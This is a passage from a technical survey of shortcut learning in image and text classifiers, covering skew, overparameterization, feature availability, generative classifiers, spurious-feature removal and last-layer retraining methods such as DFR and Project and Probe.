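This classifier makes no errors in training. Suppose a new minority example is as hard as the hardest majority one, with an invariant feature of 0.5. Its score is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong. The same animal on its usual background would score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1. The classifier misclassifies every minority example whose invariant feature is below 0.75.

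Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority with invariant features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the data that way. Leaving out small correction terms, the weight on a shortcut of size 1 satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If the minority is tiny, r is close to 0 and the weight is at least about 1. Reversing the shortcut then changes a score by about 2, enough to turn a score of 1 into −1. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the weight must be 0. The theorem assumes that the norm grows with sample size. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that rare, difficult examples cause this growth, but they leave the explanation to later work.

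The same reasoning applies to a failure where no correlation is visible in the data. The researchers tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, in the same proportions for both animals. When every test image was green, the accuracy of a standard image network fell by at least 20 percentage points. The researchers traced the loss to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which no one looking at the photographs would notice.

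### Statistical skew

The four-point data have no geometric skew, but gradient descent still puts weight on the shortcut if it stops after a finite time. For a loss that falls exponentially with the score, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training process exactly. Starting from zero weights, after training time t (the number of steps times the step size),

$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

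For p = 0.9, the formulas give these weights:

| Training time t | Invariant weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut weight ÷ invariant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

At the start, every example has the same loss, so all examples influence the first steps equally. The shortcut is right for 90% of examples (p = 0.9) and wrong for 10%, so its weight grows 0.8 times as fast as the invariant weight. As the scores rise, the losses and gradients shrink, and progress slows to a logarithmic rate. The shortcut weight never falls, but it levels off at half the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the invariant weight slowly outgrows it. Training a thousand times longer, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps, only halves the ratio of the shortcut weight to the invariant weight. If the shortcut is uncorrelated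 with the label (p = 0.5), its weight stays at zero.

A classifier with these weights still gets all four points right, but it fails when the animal is harder to recognize than in training or the background is more striking. This effect is called *statistical skew*. At t = 10, the classifier misclassifies any minority example whose invariant feature is less than 0.46 of its usual size, and at t = 1,000 the limit is 0.17.

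Networks trained on real data usually have both problems, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them. They made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an example changes the average loss but adds no new point to fit, so it doesn't change the geometry. On digits and small photographs, networks trained on the repeated data lost more accuracy when the shortcut changed than networks trained on the balanced data did.

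The theory is nearly complete for linear models on easy tasks, since these models ignore the shortcut when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes of shortcut reliance in deep networks and harder tasks, and they doubt that one remedy will address them all.

### Large models can memorize the exceptions

Geometric skew depends on a model's ability to fit every training example, including minority examples. A model with more than enough parameters to do this is *overparameterized*. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of models trained on a reweighted loss, in which all four groups count equally. Without reweighting, accuracy on the worst group was poor at every size.

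Their artificial dataset has 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example has 100 invariant coordinates, equal to the label plus noise of variance 100, and 100 shortcut coordinates, equal to the background attribute plus noise of variance 1. They passed the coordinates through a layer of random features, whose number set the model's size, and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 71.5%, with a model too small to fit all the training data. It levelled off at about 45% for very large models, although their average accuracy was higher.

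Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models learn whichever solution requires them to memorize the fewest examples. Their simulation fits this account. Averaging the 100 invariant coordinates leaves noise as large as the signal, so the best rule based on them is right for 84.1% of examples in every group, and a model that uses it has to memorize the other 15.9%, about 476 examples. The average of the shortcut coordinates identifies the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that uses the shortcut has to memorize only the 300 minority examples. If the groups were equal in size, it would have to memorize 1,500. Consistent with this, larger models had better worst-group accuracy in the experiments when the groups were equal, and also when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with pure noise.

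A simpler linear version, with one invariant feature, one shortcut and many noise features, allows a proof. The model can memorize individual examples by putting extra weight on the noise features. The squared norm of a solution based on the shortcut therefore grows with the number of minority examples, while the squared norm of a solution based on the invariant feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. If the minority is at most one in 2,001 examples, the shortcut is precise enough and there are enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group. Without noise features, a model trained on the reweighted loss can misclassify less than a quarter of its worst group.

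Image data followed the same pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy for models trained on the reweighted loss.

| Dataset | Best small model | Models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 71.5% | about 45% |
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

Reweighting does not help the large models because it does not change the classifier they end up with. Once a linear model can separate the classes, long training without regularization (a penalty on large model weights) leads to the max-margin classifier, however the examples are weighted. Discarding majority examples works because it reduces the number of examples a model must memorize if it relies on the invariant feature. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data, with all groups equal in size, had an average accuracy of 88.9% and a worst-group accuracy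 of 84.9%. The best small model, trained on all the data with reweighting, had an average accuracy within 0.2 points of the large model's, but its worst-group accuracy was only 74.4%.

Reweighting can still be useful for large networks. Seo and Han's reweighted Waterbirds network matched the one they trained on reduced data. The argument applies to models trained with little regularization until they fit every training example, so it doesn't cover networks that are stopped early or trained with a penalty on large weights.

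### Predictivity and availability

So far, the shortcut's advantage has come from the number of examples it fits and the noise in each feature. Features also differ in how easily a network can extract them from the input, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls *availability*. The paper distinguishes this from *predictivity*, which is how often a feature alone gives the right label.

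They generated pairs of features, a core feature with a predictivity of 90% and a shortcut feature whose predictivity was the same or lower, and embedded both in inputs with 100 dimensions. Multiplying a feature by a constant before embedding it made it more available, much as a background that fills most of a photograph contributes more pixels than the bird in front of it. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and compared each network's decisions with those of the statistically best classifier, which uses the shortcut only as much as its predictivity justifies. The difference is the *shortcut bias*, which ranges from −1 to 1.

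When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias in tests where the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and predictivity was 85%.

Linear models had little bias in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, whereas the linear classifiers of Nagarajan and colleagues relied heavily on the shortcut. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlap and the inputs vary in only two directions, so a linear model cannot memorize the exceptions, and it can cancel the scaling by adjusting two weights. A bias appears once the network has a hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input.

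Hermann and colleagues also analyse very wide networks with one hidden layer, using an approximation called the neural tangent kernel. In a linear network, availability makes no difference. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product

$$a_i\,\mu_i$$

has the greater influence, where a_i is the availability of feature i and μ_i measures its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the weaker feature gains the greater influence once it is about 24% more available. The result gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size. It also assumes small variance within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a polynomial, so the 24% should not be read as a threshold for real networks.

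Tests on images gave similar results. In pictures with a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. On a version of Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 99%, networks used the background more than the statistically best classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat. Availability therefore adds to the effect of the training proportions, and a developer can reduce availability's effect by changing the images, without collecting more minority examples.

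### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Several methods for training robust classifiers, including JTT, assume that networks learn shortcuts early. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this happens in a case where the invariant feature is more complex than the shortcut.

The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, so it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither of these numbers predicts the label on its own, so a network has to learn their combination. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a minority share λ of examples. The other numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers, with a fresh batch of examples at each step.

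Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the two layers align, so that each unit's response to the shortcut pushes the output in the right direction for the majority.
2. The shortcut weight then grows exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but from a much smaller initial push, so they stay far behind. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on nearly every input equals the shortcut.
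3. For the rest of training, the majority examples have high scores and therefore small gradients. The shortcut weight grows more slowly, but the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

At the end of training, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority group and close to 0% on the minority group, and it approaches these limits as d grows. During training, the network sees about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, so a lack of data does not explain the failure.

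The theorem has strong assumptions. It requires small initial weights, large batches and a wide enough network. Most importantly, the minority share λ must shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as the input dimension d grows. A dataset with a fixed 5% minority, like Waterbirds, does not satisfy this in the limit. Only the last phase needs this assumption about λ, so the shortcut still dominates early in training when the minority share is fixed.

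For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. With d = 100 and a large enough minority, the shortcut weight first rose and then fell, and several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept the shortcut, which bears on whether a network that relies on a shortcut has also encoded the invariant feature. In the simplified calculation, for a single unit, the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight at time

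$$\tau = \frac{\ln\!\left(\sqrt{\gamma}\,/\,w_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

where w₀ is the initial XOR weight. If w₀ is 0.01, this takes about 13 units of time with a 10% minority and 59 with a 1% minority. A rarer minority therefore delays the invariant feature considerably but does not exclude it, if training continues for long enough. This fits the Waterbirds experiments, where ERM's worst-group accuracy rose steeply after the first pass through the data.

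### A different training objective

All the classifiers above are *discriminative*, meaning they learn to predict the label directly from the input. A *generative* classifier instead learns what inputs of each class look like and picks the class under which a new input is most probable. A discriminative model can reach a low loss using only the background, but a generative one has to model the bird as well. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests whether this reduces reliance on shortcuts.

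The simulation has one invariant feature, equal to the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. This feature alone is enough to classify nearly every example. A shortcut feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the other 1,024 features are pure noise. The simulation compares logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and assumes that both have the same spread.

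The two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA was far more accurate on the minority groups. Its accuracy was almost the same on the majority and minority groups, and it gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression gave the shortcut substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. It also put more weight on the noise features and used the shortcut to offset the resulting errors.

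When Li and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the invariant feature from 0.15 to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA was less accurate than logistic regression both in-distribution and on the minority groups.

The formula for LDA partly explains the change. If the features are independent within each class, LDA weights each one by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, this is 1.6/0.36, or 4.4. For the invariant feature, it is 2/0.0225, or 89, when the standard deviation is 0.15, but only 2/0.36, or 5.6, when it is 0.6. The shortcut's weight rises from 5% of the invariant feature's to 80%. At the larger standard deviation, even with unlimited data, LDA would correctly classify about 99.9% of the majority and 63% of the minority, whereas the invariant feature alone would correctly classify 95% of both.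 LDA gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the invariant feature is one of them. The calculation does not explain why logistic regression did better on small samples.

Which method did better depended on the strength of the shortcut and the amount of noise. In some settings logistic regression was better both in-distribution and on the minority, in some LDA was better on both, and in others logistic regression was better in-distribution and LDA was better on the minority. With 32 training examples, LDA tended to do better when the noise was strong, because logistic regression overfitted the noise.

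Li and colleagues also tested modern generative models, of the kinds used to produce images and text, on five standard datasets. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group. For FMoW (satellite images), that group is the worst region in a later period. For Camelyon17 (tissue images), the second figure is instead accuracy on a hospital absent from the training data.

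| Dataset | ERM | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on the second measure every time, but some of the comparisons overstate their advantage. Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and tuned them without group labels, which probably explains why ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is well below that in other studies. On CelebA, a discriminative network trained with equal numbers of examples from each class had a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, nearly matching the generative classifier, and a higher in-distribution accuracy of 94.1%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained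 8 points in worst-group accuracy but lost 11 points in average accuracy.

The cleanest evidence that the objective itself matters comes from CivilComments, where Li and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and size on different objectives. The discriminative network had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. A network trained to model the text as well, but without regard to the label, reached 35.4%. Only the network trained to model the text *given* the label did better, at 61.4%. During training, the discriminative network's gradients on majority examples soon vanished, as the theory of statistical skew would suggest. The generative network's gradients did not, so it kept learning from examples it could already classify. However, an image classifier of this kind has to run its network many times for every candidate label, which Li and colleagues consider impractical at present.

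### Removing the shortcut can lower accuracy

A developer who knows the shortcut can delete it from the inputs, but this can lower accuracy even when the shortcut contains no information that the other features lack, as Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*.

The smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a target equal to 2z₁ + 2z₂. The shortcut, s = z₁ + αz₂, is a combination of the core features. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s is 1 and the target is 2. Because z₂ is 0, this example doesn't show how z₂ affects the target. As before, training finds the solution with the smallest norm.

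Without the shortcut, the model learns the rule 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With the shortcut, it learns z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller norm than a single weight of 2. Since s is z₁ + αz₂, this rule is equivalent to 2z₁ + αz₂. The shortcut therefore gives z₂ a weight of α, even though z₂ never varied in training. The true weight of z₂ is 2, so a weight of α is better than ignoring z₂ if α is between 0 and 4, and worse otherwise.

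Adding a third core feature shows why removal affects groups differently. Let the target be 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the shortcut z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with a training example in which only z₁ is nonzero. The model with the shortcut then gives z₂ a weight of 2, which is exactly right, and z₃ a weight of −2, which is worse than the 0 it would have without the shortcut. Removing the shortcut harms groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps those whose members differ mainly in z₃. (One sentence in the paper names the two groups the other way round, but its figures give this result.)

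In general, removing the shortcut raises the error if its weight is not too large and it relates to the target in the same way in the directions the training data cover and in those they miss. Which directions matter depends on the group. Khani and Liang prove that one cannot tell from the shortcut and the labels alone whether removal will help, except in the trivial case where one is a multiple of the other. Balancing the data so that the two are uncorrelated therefore does not determine whether removal will help.

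In a test on CelebA, small networks were trained on 1,000 labelled portraits to tell whether a person wears lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut.

| Group | Share | With the shortcut | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings (majority) | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | −3.4 |
| Lipstick and earrings (majority) | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | −10.9 |
| Lipstick only (minority) | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | +5.6 |
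| Earrings only (minority) | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | +25.8 |
| **All** | **100%** | **83.5%** | **82.5%** | **−1.0** |

As with ERM and JTT on Waterbirds, one model is more accurate on both majority groups and the other on both minority groups. If the mix within the majority and within the minority stays the same, the two models have the same average accuracy when about 60% of the portraits come from majority groups. In the source, 68% do, so removing the shortcut lowered the average.

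The changes were larger in a test on toxic online comments, where Khani and Liang removed words for identities such as "gay". Average accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but it fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay" and rose by 19 on harmless ones containing the word. Part of the 40-point fall may come from faulty labels, since annotators had sometimes marked harmless mentions of the word as toxic.

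In another experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts, because more examples leave fewer directions for the shortcut to fill in. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the shortcut to label 50,000 further portraits, then trained a second model, without the shortcut, on these and the original 1,000. The second model averaged 83.2% accuracy, nearly matching the first, and its accuracy on people with earrings only was 58.7%.

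Removing one shortcut can also increase a model's reliance on another when the model uses both to fit the training data. In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the weight on the remaining shortcut rose from 2/3 to 1. On CelebA, they started from a model that used both hair colour and earrings. After they removed hair colour, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick, already the worst group, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

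## Last-layer retraining: the network holds both features

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, some units of a network learned the invariant feature while others kept the shortcut. If large image networks behave the same way, a network that labels birds by their background may also contain the features needed to label them by their bodies.

An image classifier such as ResNet-50, the usual network in Waterbirds experiments, has two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is everything before the last layer, turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x), 2,048 of them in ResNet-50. The last layer multiplies these features by weights and adds them up to give each class a score:

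$$\text{scores}(x) = W\,h(x) + b.$$

The network predicts the class with the highest score, so its last layer is a linear classifier like those in the simulations, except that its inputs are learned features. A network can fail on waterbirds on land because its extractor computes little about the bird, or because its last layer gives the bird features too little weight compared with the background features. Only the first problem requires a new extractor.

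### Testing for the bird without the background

To tell the two problems apart, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks by ERM on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

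| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a bird on the wrong background during training, and it misclassifies most images in its worst group. When the background is removed, it recognizes birds about as well as the other networks do. The network in the last row is a control that had no background shortcut to learn, but it also loses 20 points on ordinary images, so an unfamiliar background can lower accuracy even without a shortcut.

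All these networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so they may have learned to recognize birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks on images with two halves. The top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed one of a pair that was harder to tell apart: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

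When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers then fitted a new linear classifier to each network's features, using data in which the top half was uninformative. For digits and clothes, this classifier had high worst-group accuracy, so the features contained information about the bottom half. For cars and trucks, the hardest pair, it did not predict the label well. But when the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three pairs.

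### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this test into a training method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced data.
2. Freeze the extractor and discard the last layer.
3. Take held-out images with group labels, and drop images at random until every group is as small as the smallest.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

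They repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets and average the resulting weights. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune.

One test case was hair colour in CelebA, which in full has 202,599 celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes. In the hair-colour task, women who are not blond make up 44% of the data, men who are not blond 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. Gender is the shortcut because 94% of the blond people are women.

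The table compares DFR with ERM and with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
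| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

ERM and DFR use the same extractor, so the 41-point gain on CelebA comes entirely from the new last layer. Much of the gap between groups therefore comes from how the network weights its features. The result also helps separate the two explanations for ERM's errors on blond men, their rarity and the misleading association with gender. The few blond men in the training data were enough for the extractor to learn usable features, but their rarity may still have harmed the old last layer, which had fitted those few portraits almost perfectly.

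The comparison with group DRO is slightly uneven because DFR fits weights to the validation images, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. But group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set.

### Balance matters more than retraining

Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set, which would mean the method needs no group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data in each set constant.

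Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. Better balance did not help on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

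Hill and colleagues also explain the earlier reports. Some of the Waterbirds experiments had used the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. Others had given extra weight to examples that ERM gets wrong, which raises the influence of minority groups without identifying those groups. Retraining the last layer is therefore a way to use balanced data with little compute, and it has little effect without some source of balance.

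Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose a partial remedy that needs no group labels. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the features of a frozen network. As in the simulations, a max-margin classifier favours features on a large scale, because they need only small weights. Let λ_k be the variance of the features along direction k, and v_k the weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. The quantity that the classifier minimizes is then

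$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A direction with 25 times the variance of another needs only 1/25 of the squared weight to have the same effect on the output. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on artificial data in which the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the invariant feature. They derive the weights that the whitened classifier approaches as the data grow when noise features outnumber training examples. With the simulation's values, these weights are 0.97 for the invariant feature and 0.004 for the shortcut. After multiplying by the shortcut's larger scale, its influence is only about 2% of the invariant feature's. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks, and it can improve DFR. However, whitening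 helps only when the shortcut lies in the high-variance directions, and it can inflate noise when there are about as many features as examples.

### Robust training mostly changes the last layer

DFR also lets researchers compare feature extractors, because it fits each one's last layer equally well. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses DFR to study what robust training changes inside a network. On Waterbirds, the ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and the group DRO network 90.6%. Refitting both last layers changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points once both had a new last layer.

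The reverse test led to the same conclusion. Refitting the last layer did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the refitting data came from later years than the training data. The last-layer weights from group DRO were already nearly optimal for its features.

Group DRO needs a strong penalty on large weights to work well, and this penalty also acts mainly on the last layer. Among ERM networks trained on CelebA with different penalty settings, the one with no penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining and the highest after it.

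Architecture and pretraining made much more difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of two other image datasets. On every dataset except chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy after refitting increased almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy across networks. ConvNeXt, a more recent image network with more extensive pretraining, gave the best results. With ERM followed by DFR, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

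Much of the accuracy on Waterbirds comes from features the network learned in pretraining. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% after the researchers fitted a last layer on the Waterbirds validation set. Training its feature extractor on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. For one version of ConvNeXt, the same training raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. That model was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of what a network learns in the presence of a shortcut. Training on the target task mattered more on CelebA, where the best extractor without such training reached 88.3% and the best one with it reached 92.2%.

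The features also retain the shortcut. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to predict the background of Waterbirds images instead of the bird, it reached about 91% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, however, gender became harder to predict from the features of many networks as training went on.

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other frozen pretrained networks, including vision transformers and CLIP. Instead of DFR's balanced images, it uses the validation images with the highest loss in each class, so it needs no group labels. It adjusts the feature vectors of some training examples until a last layer fitted to those vectors does better on these hard images.

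### The trade-off shrinks but does not disappear

DFR lowered average accuracy on all four datasets, so the gain for the worst group came with losses elsewhere. On Waterbirds, the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Minority groups account for only 5% of that average, and their accuracy must lie between the worst-group figure and 100%. Majority-group accuracy was therefore between 98.0% and 99.3% for ERM and between 93.9% and 94.3% for DFR, a drop of 3.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

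If each model is about as accurate on both minority groups as on its worst group, ERM beats DFR on any target with more than about 78% majority images. That threshold is close to the 74% found for ERM and JTT. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 41 points, while accuracy on the other three groups combined fell by about 4.5. MultiNLI had the most favorable trade-off, as worst-group accuracy rose by 8.8 points and average accuracy fell by 0.7.

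Part of the loss may come from fitting the new last layer to few images, and another part comes from giving up useful information. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds. Accuracy improved when backgrounds were misleading but fell slightly on ordinary photographs, where they point out that the background helps to identify the object.

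A better extractor reduces this second loss of accuracy because, as in the simulations, the background adds little when the features describe the bird almost without error. The ConvNeXt's accuracy is at least 97.2% in every group, so no other classifier can beat it by more than 2.8 points on any mixture of the Waterbirds groups. The limit is 7.1 points for the ResNet-50 with DFR and 7.8 for the best CelebA network. On harder tasks with weaker features, the best weights still depend on the target.

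### Project and Probe: new weights for each target

DFR uses one balanced last layer as a compromise across all targets. A developer with a few labelled examples from the target could instead fit the last layer to those, without any group labels. But an extractor may produce 1,024 features, and a few examples cannot determine that many weights. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the plentiful source data to narrow the choice of weights. Unlike CosMoS, from the same team, it needs target labels.

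The first step, *project*, finds the direction in feature space that best predicts the label on the source data. It then repeatedly finds the best direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that each new direction adds something they lack, until it has d directions. The second step, *probe*, reduces each target example to its d values along these directions and fits a linear classifier to those values. In the main experiments, this step used between 4 and 256 labelled target examples.

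Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the result can be than the best linear classifier for the target. Let w* be the weights of that best classifier, Π_d the projection onto the chosen directions and M the number of target examples. Leaving out constant factors, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{excess loss} \;\lesssim\; \left\|(I-\Pi_d)\,w^{*}\right\| + \frac{\sqrt{d}+B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}},$$

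where B is the largest possible loss on one example. The first term, the bias, is the length of the part of w* that lies outside the chosen directions. It falls as d grows and reaches zero when the directions span the whole feature space. The second term, the variance, comes from estimating d weights with M examples. Going from 1 direction to 64 multiplies the √d part by eight, and it takes 64 times as many examples to undo this. The shift between source and target affects only the bias.

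An example with two features shows why the severity of the shift matters. Each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise. The invariant feature has noise variance 1 everywhere, and the shortcut has noise variance 1/4 in the source. The first direction weights them 1 to 4 and classifies 98.7% of source examples correctly.

| Shortcut's noise variance in the target | Best weights, invariant to shortcut | Accuracy with 1 direction | Best accuracy with 2 directions | Bias term with 1 direction |
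|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (mild shift) | 1 to 2 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 0.22 |
| 4 (severe shift) | 4 to 1 | 73.2% | 86.8% | 0.88 |

The bias term assumes that w* has length 1. A second direction can add at most 0.6 points under the mild shift, and poor weight estimates from a small sample could easily lose more than that. Under the severe shift, the second direction can add 13.6 points, which justifies the extra examples.

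The experiments followed this pattern. On Waterbirds and CelebA targets where the source's spurious correlation still held, a single direction worked best, because the best available classifier keeps whatever the shortcut contributes to the first direction. On targets made up of minority groups, the classifier has to put weight on other directions, so the method needed more directions and more labelled examples.

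Chen and colleagues report gains of 5 to 15% when target data are scarce, compared with methods such as fitting all the features directly. On Living17, a dataset of 17 animal classes whose target images show different subtypes from the source, accuracy with one labelled example per class was 91.2%, against 87.1% for the direct fit. With five per class, it was 99.2% against 98.8%. The method needs more labels than these one or five per class, because the researchers used additional labelled target data to choose the number of directions and other settings.

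### Where reweighting fails

A new last layer can use only the information that the feature extractor provides. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained one network's last layer on images with altered textures. On images where shape and texture conflict, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. The share was 81.4% for a network with all its layers trained on the altered images.

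Reweighting also fails when there are too few minority examples. Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately created such conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, including only 8 training and 2 validation images of each minority group. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, without pretraining.

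The table gives worst-group accuracy for the versions in which both classes have a minority group, and for Follicles, a naturally unbalanced medical dataset. The last column shows Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which generates altered images that change the network's prediction. A second network, trained on balanced data, stands in for a human expert and selects the images whose true class has not changed. CFKD then adds these images to the training set.

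| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (dark or bright square) | brightness of the background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, smiling | opacity of an added watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 51.2% |
| CelebA, blond | gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour in tissue) | colouring that differs by hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 45.9% |
| Follicles (stage of ovarian follicles) | size of the follicle | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

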